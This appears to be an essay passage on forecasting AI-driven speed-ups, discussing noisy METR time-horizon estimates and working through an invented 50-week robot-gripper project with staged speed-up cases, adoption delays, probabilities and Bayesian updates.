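METR can measure a model's time horizon well only if the model fails some tasks and passes others. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and its estimated horizon of about 12 hours has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress even if the horizon doubles every four months. METR's David Rein emphasizes that the measurement is "extremely noisy" (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

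METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would need for them. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its calculations, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

The time-horizon scale itself may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast based on growth over the easier range would overestimate later progress.

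The trend could also speed up. METR put the plausible range for the acceleration at Anthropic at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next 12 months but has little confidence in that conclusion. Naam cites two economists who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra of METR calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

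### The case for expecting more than the tests show

All these cautions could lead a forecaster to expect too little. Anthropic says it made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics, and attributes the gains with the robot dog to "much more general scaling". If so, a company can make its models better at robotics without planning to, and a forecaster who looks only at robotics research will get no warning. GPT-6 Astra's success against specialised robot-arm policies is another example. (Circuit boards are a weaker example, because Anthropic had been working on electrical engineering with Diode.)

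Careful forecasters have also been too cautious about software. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative". Some expectations have been too high. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than before.

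The robot-dog tasks that Claude completed involved writing code, a skill that companies do train their models on intensively. General scaling therefore helped Claude apply an existing skill to a new use, which is a smaller step than learning to machine a joint or find a crack. Anthropic acknowledges that models that can write control policies or design robots may face substantial barriers, but thinks it would be unwise to rule out rapid progress in hardware. Forecasters could reasonably give very large speed-ups a real probability in programming, design and simulation, while keeping a separate and much lower range for physical work.

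### A 50-week project

Suppose several companies each need about 50 weeks to develop a new gripper for a warehouse robot. The forecast needs a milestone that an outsider could check. One possible milestone is that, by the end of 2029, ten such projects have finished with a median time of 25 weeks or less. Each project is timed from when the customer signs the brief to when the gripper passes a test specified in the brief.

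The next step is to divide the 50 weeks into stages and give each a range of speed-ups. In this invented project, design and programming take 20 weeks, simulation and analysis take 10, and fabrication and testing take 20. The stages follow one another, so their times add up as in Amdahl's law:

| Stage | Without AI | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and programming | 20 weeks | 1.2 times as fast: 16.7 weeks | 3 times: 6.7 weeks | 20 times: 1 week |
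| Simulation and analysis | 10 weeks | 1.2 times: 8.3 weeks | 2 times: 5 weeks | 5 times: 2 weeks |
| Fabrication and testing | 20 weeks | No change: 20 weeks | 1.2 times: 16.7 weeks | 2 times: 10 weeks |
| Whole project | 50 weeks | 45 weeks | 28 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Project speed-up | | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The low figure of 1.2 for design and programming is close to METR's estimate for the developers who took part in both of its trials. The high figure of 20 is the headline result from the robot dog, so it assumes that a gain measured against beginners on a few hours' work would also apply to 20 weeks of expert work. The central figure of 3 is based on a judgement that better models will do more than the trials have measured so far.

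For fabrication, suppose the 20 weeks consist of four prototype rounds of five weeks each. A speed-up of 2 means the team needs only two rounds. The central speed-up of 1.2 saves 3.3 weeks on average, as would happen if two projects in three avoided one round. AI does not make the printers or the tests faster in either case.

The high case depends mostly on fabrication, which takes 10 of its 13 weeks. Changing one speed-up at a time shows this:

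| Speed-up changed in the high case | Project time if it is half as large | Project time if it is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Design and programming (20) | 14 weeks | 12.5 weeks |
| Simulation and analysis (5) | 15 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Fabrication and testing (2) | 23 weeks | 8 weeks |

The project takes 13 weeks if the team needs two prototype rounds and 23 if it needs four. Raising the design speed-up from 20 to 40 makes little difference, since even instant design would save only one week. A much lower speed-up would matter more. If it were 3 instead of 20, the high case would take almost 19 weeks instead of 13.

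The central case takes 28 weeks and narrowly misses the milestone. With design and simulation at their central values, fabrication would have to become 1.5 times as fast to bring the project down to the required 25 weeks.

### Adoption and probability

A forecast based on when a model first demonstrates an ability would leave out the time companies need to approve new tools, connect them to their equipment and learn to use them well. For some companies, customers' confidentiality rules will add to the delay. Suppose the total delay is 18 months. A 25-week project has to start by early July 2029 to finish by the end of the year, so the tools must be available by about January 2028. If the delay were only six months, they could become available a year later.

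A forecaster could give the tools available at the start of 2028 a 35% chance of matching the low case, 50% the central case and 15% the high case. The low case never meets the milestone and the high case always does. The real values will vary around the central case, so the forecaster could give that case a 30% chance of meeting it. The total is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.15, or 30%. If there is a 60% chance that enough companies adopt the tools in time, the forecast is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%.

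These inputs are judgements, and another forecaster could defend a final answer of 8% or 35%. Writing down each input separately at least shows where two forecasters disagree.

The three cases also assume that the stages speed up together. If each stage independently had a 15% chance of reaching its high value, all three would do so only 0.3% of the time, instead of 15%. The stages are probably somewhat linked, because the same models would help with design and simulation. Fabrication is less closely linked, because reducing the number of prototype rounds also depends on how well simulators predict friction and wear.

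### Observations that should change the forecast

A new result should move the forecast a lot only if it is much more likely in a world where the milestone will be met than in one where it won't. The table starts from 18% and applies Bayes' rule to each observation separately. The probabilities in the middle columns are again judgements:

| Observation by the end of 2028 | Chance of seeing it if the milestone will be met | Chance of seeing it if not | New forecast |
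|---|---|---|---|
| Another model sets up an unfamiliar robot within minutes | 95% | 85% | 20% |
| Expert roboticists work at least 3 times as fast with AI in a randomised trial | 60% | 30% | 31% |
| The same trial finds a speed-up of 1.2 or less | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Matched projects with AI need two prototype rounds instead of four | 60% | 15% | 47% |
| Companies' records show project times down by a third | 70% | 10% | 61% |

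Another example of quick set-up would barely change the forecast, because most forecasters already expect it. A trial with experts would test the design figure directly. If it showed a speed-up of 1.2 and nothing else changed, the central case would rise from 28 weeks to 38. A speed-up of 3 would leave the central case at 28 weeks, but the forecaster could be more confident in it.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the study of four engineers at AKE. Suppose task times vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1 in their natural logarithm. If the tasks are independent, researchers need about 15.7/(ln k)² tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up by a factor of k at the usual 5% significance level. That is 33 tasks with AI and 33 without for a factor of 2, but about 470 in each group for a factor of 1.2. A small trial that finds no significant effect would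 therefore not justify the drop to 5%.

Evidence that AI reduces the number of prototype rounds would be more informative than evidence that it speeds up design, because no trial has yet measured its effect on the number of rounds. Two rounds instead of four would cut the central case to 22 weeks, which meets the milestone. Researchers would have to compare projects of similar difficulty, since a company might use AI first on its easiest grippers.

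Shorter development cycles at companies would be the best evidence, because cycle times there include waiting, breakage and redesign. If cycle times fell by a third, 50-week projects would already be taking about 33 weeks. If the number of prototype rounds also fell, a forecaster should not apply both updates in full, because that would partly count the same improvement twice. If good records up to the end of 2028 showed no such fall in cycle times, the forecast should drop from 18% to about 7%.
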